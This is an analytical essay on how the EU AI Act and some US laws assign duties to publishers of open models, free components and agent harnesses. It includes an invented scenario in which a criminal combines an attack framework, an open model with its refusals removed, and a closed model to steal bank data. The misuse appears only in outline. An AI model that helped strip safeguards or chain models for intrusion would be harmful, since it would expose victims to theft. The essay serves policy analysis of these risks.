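Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems for consultation in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An employer could therefore not avoid the rules by dividing the screening of job applicants among several agents. The draft covers combined agents only when their joint purpose is already on the high-risk list.

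A harness without a model may not be an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and a harness relies on the model for that inference. ARTEX and OpenClaw may therefore count as tools or components, which have a separate exemption.

### Free components

Under Article 25(4), a company that builds a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment system, from other suppliers' components must make a written agreement with each supplier. The agreement covers the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, exempts suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, only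 encourages these suppliers to document their work.

The 2026 amendment added AI models to the items for which a supplier may need an agreement. The list of exempt items does not mention models, so a free specialist model, such as a biological design tool, is exempt only if it counts as a tool or component. It probably does, because Recital 89 suggests model cards (standard descriptions of a model) as one way to document free components.

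Developers of open general-purpose models are not exempt from the agreements Article 25(4) requires, and it is hard to see how they would comply. Thousands of companies may download the same weights without contacting the developer, and the developer can't sign agreements with companies it doesn't know about. The Commission may clarify this in guidelines planned for 2026. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists responsibilities along the value chain, the sequence of suppliers behind a product, among the planned subjects.

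The company that assembles the system has the most duties. Anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of its provider, the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for supplying it. The original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access. It is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the accompanying documents could be enough for this.

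As of December 2026, the duty from which Article 25(4) exempts publishers does not yet apply to anyone. The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Open models

Providers of general-purpose models already have duties, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four:

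- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) exempts developers of open models from having to provide technical documentation to regulators and information to companies that build on their models. Those based outside the EU also don't need a representative there. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, publishing weights reveals little about that data.

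The exemption applies only to components released under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission (2025) says that a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have contained the second requirement, so a model can be called "open weights" and still not qualify. A developer may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided that the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single out particular users. A publisher can therefore forbid hacking without losing the exemption, although criminals are unlikely to obey the licence.

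The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others that are equally capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models.

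Training compute is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to misuse. The operators of the exposed ARTEX servers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, not the largest available. A harness can also make a model more dangerous without using any training compute.

### One invented attack

Suppose a student in Porto publishes a free attack framework as a personal project. A company in Asia releases an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a volunteer removes its refusals and reposts it. A US company rents out a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A criminal connects the framework to both models, using the open one to plan and the closed one for the difficult steps, and steals customer records from a Spanish bank.

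| Who | Duties under the AI Act | Could they help prevent the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Student | None | No |
| Volunteer | Probably none | No |
| Open-weight developer | Copyright policy and training-data summary | No |
| Closed-model supplier | All four general duties, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Possibly |
| Criminal | None that matters here | No, but criminal law applies |

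The student may be outside the Act for a second reason. Supplying a model or system, whether free or paid for, counts as putting it on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity, and a personal project may not be one.

The volunteer avoids becoming the model's provider because the change took so little computing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change usually counts as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If removing the refusals took 10²⁰ operations, the volunteer used one 20,000th of that threshold. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could still argue that removing refusals is a significant change, but its FAQ suggests that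 it would rarely do so.

If training the open model had taken more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer would have had to assess the systemic risk before anyone was harmed. According to the guidelines, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how alterations above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This implies that developers should anticipate smaller alterations, such as removing refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested altered versions of gpt-oss. After release, the developer could do much less. It would have to report serious incidents it learned of, but it could not monitor how the model was used on other people's computers. The Commission can order a model's recall from the market, but this would not remove the criminal's copy.

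The US company has these duties even though it is outside the EU. It must report incidents to which its model leads "directly or indirectly", so it could not avoid reporting by blaming the harness. But the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether stolen bank records qualify.

If the criminal commits the theft using only the open model, nobody who published a component has a duty under the Act to prevent it. Other laws may still apply. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs made mainly for hacking if the distributor intends people to use them for crimes. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent, which is difficult when the author says the tool is for learning and authorised testing.

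### Why the exemption exists, and what it misses

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for treating open models more lightly: they support research and economic growth, and publishing a model's weights and information about it already provides much of the transparency that the documentation rules are meant to secure. *Recital 104* adds that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model that poses systemic risk.

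The practical argument for exempting free components is that a volunteer who publishes a connector does not know who will use it, earns nothing from it and cannot negotiate with every company that builds it into a product. If publishing code created legal duties, many volunteers would stop, and small companies would lose components they depend on.

The objection is that risk can come from combining components, as it did in the Berkeley and ARTEMIS experiments. The Act gives the student, the volunteer and the open-weight developer few duties or none because each contribution seems minor or harmless, and it doesn't require anyone to assess what the contributions can do together. The closed-model supplier comes closest to having that duty, because it must assess systemic risk, and a thorough assessment would include running its model in public harnesses and alongside open models.

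The objection is sound, but it does not follow that harness publishers should have the missing duty. Attackers ignored the ARTEX author's warning against live use, and would probably have ignored compulsory documentation too. Compulsory testing would be more useful, but it would mostly bind identifiable publishers such as universities and security companies, since an anonymous author abroad could ignore it. A harness author also can't test against models that don't exist yet. Suppliers of powerful models are fewer and easier to find, have more money for testing, and can repeat the tests when a new harness appears.

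### A ban that takes misuse into account

The 2026 amendments make some publishers of free systems responsible for misuse by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems whose provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent such output, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification.

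Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5, so a free licence is no defence. But the authorities can take the licence into account. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explain that what a provider must do to correct the problem when people get around a system's safeguards depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

A similar rule for attack frameworks would be harder to write. Intrusion is a foreseeable use of ARTEX, but authorised testers need the same functions as attackers. They differ in having the network owner's permission, which the software can't reliably check. A framework could require proof of permission before it starts, but anyone could fork the code and remove that check. The new ban also applies to each system separately, so it may not cover two image generators that produce banned material only when combined.

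### Two proposals for dividing responsibility

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, written before OpenAI released gpt-oss, proposes that how openly a developer releases a model's weights should depend on how safe it can show the model to be. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded agreed risk thresholds but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. Developers would not release the weights of any model too dangerous for either arrangement.

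Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. This would address a weakness of voluntary rules, under which one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes an equally capable one. But a single country that stayed out could undo much of the benefit, because weights published there would be available everywhere.

The proposal has no tier for harnesses. The think tank warns that publishing code and training data along with weights gives attackers more to work with, and it wants funders to support research into which components contribute most to the risk. Its tiers would also suit harnesses poorly, because restricting access works best when a part is hard to replace. Training a leading model takes enormous computing resources, but the University of Illinois group's first hacking agents were very short programs.

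The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. It divides 15 measures among model providers, people who adapt models, services that host them, and application developers. To limit fake intimate images, for instance, providers would screen training data, adapters would add filters, hosts would remove models made to produce such images, and application developers would detect abuse and let users report it.

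The plan partly addresses agents. It recommends that developers restrict access at first if a model shows unprecedented abilities to learn by itself or to act directly in the world, for example by running commands online. It also notes that combined models may create problems beyond any single supply chain, but leaves this for later work.

Harness publishers are not among the four groups. The nearest match is the application developer, whose role in the plan is to monitor use and cut off abusers. OpenAI or Cursor can do this because customers use their services through accounts, but the student in Porto has no accounts to watch or close. GitHub could do more. The role of hosts in the plan already includes moderating models and making abusive ones harder to find, and it could extend to harnesses. However, GitHub helped run the workshop and has an obvious interest in how much work such a plan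 gives hosts.

The Partnership on AI admits that when so many groups share responsibility, some duties can be left to no one. The two proposals could work together, since tiers would limit who gets the most dangerous weights and the division of duties would cover what happens afterwards. Someone would still have to test the combinations, a task neither proposal assigns.

### The position in the United States

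The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 cover powerful models and the companies that develop them, and none has passed. They would probably not cover a free harness that includes no model.

State laws take a similar approach. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large model developers. The ARTEMIS team trained no model, so publishing a harness would not bring the team under either law.

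US export rules generally do not cover software published for anyone to obtain and pass on, except for some encryption software. The controls most relevant to AI restrict advanced chips. These controls can make it harder for a foreign company to train or run a large model, but they do not stop anyone from downloading a harness and connecting it to a model they already have.
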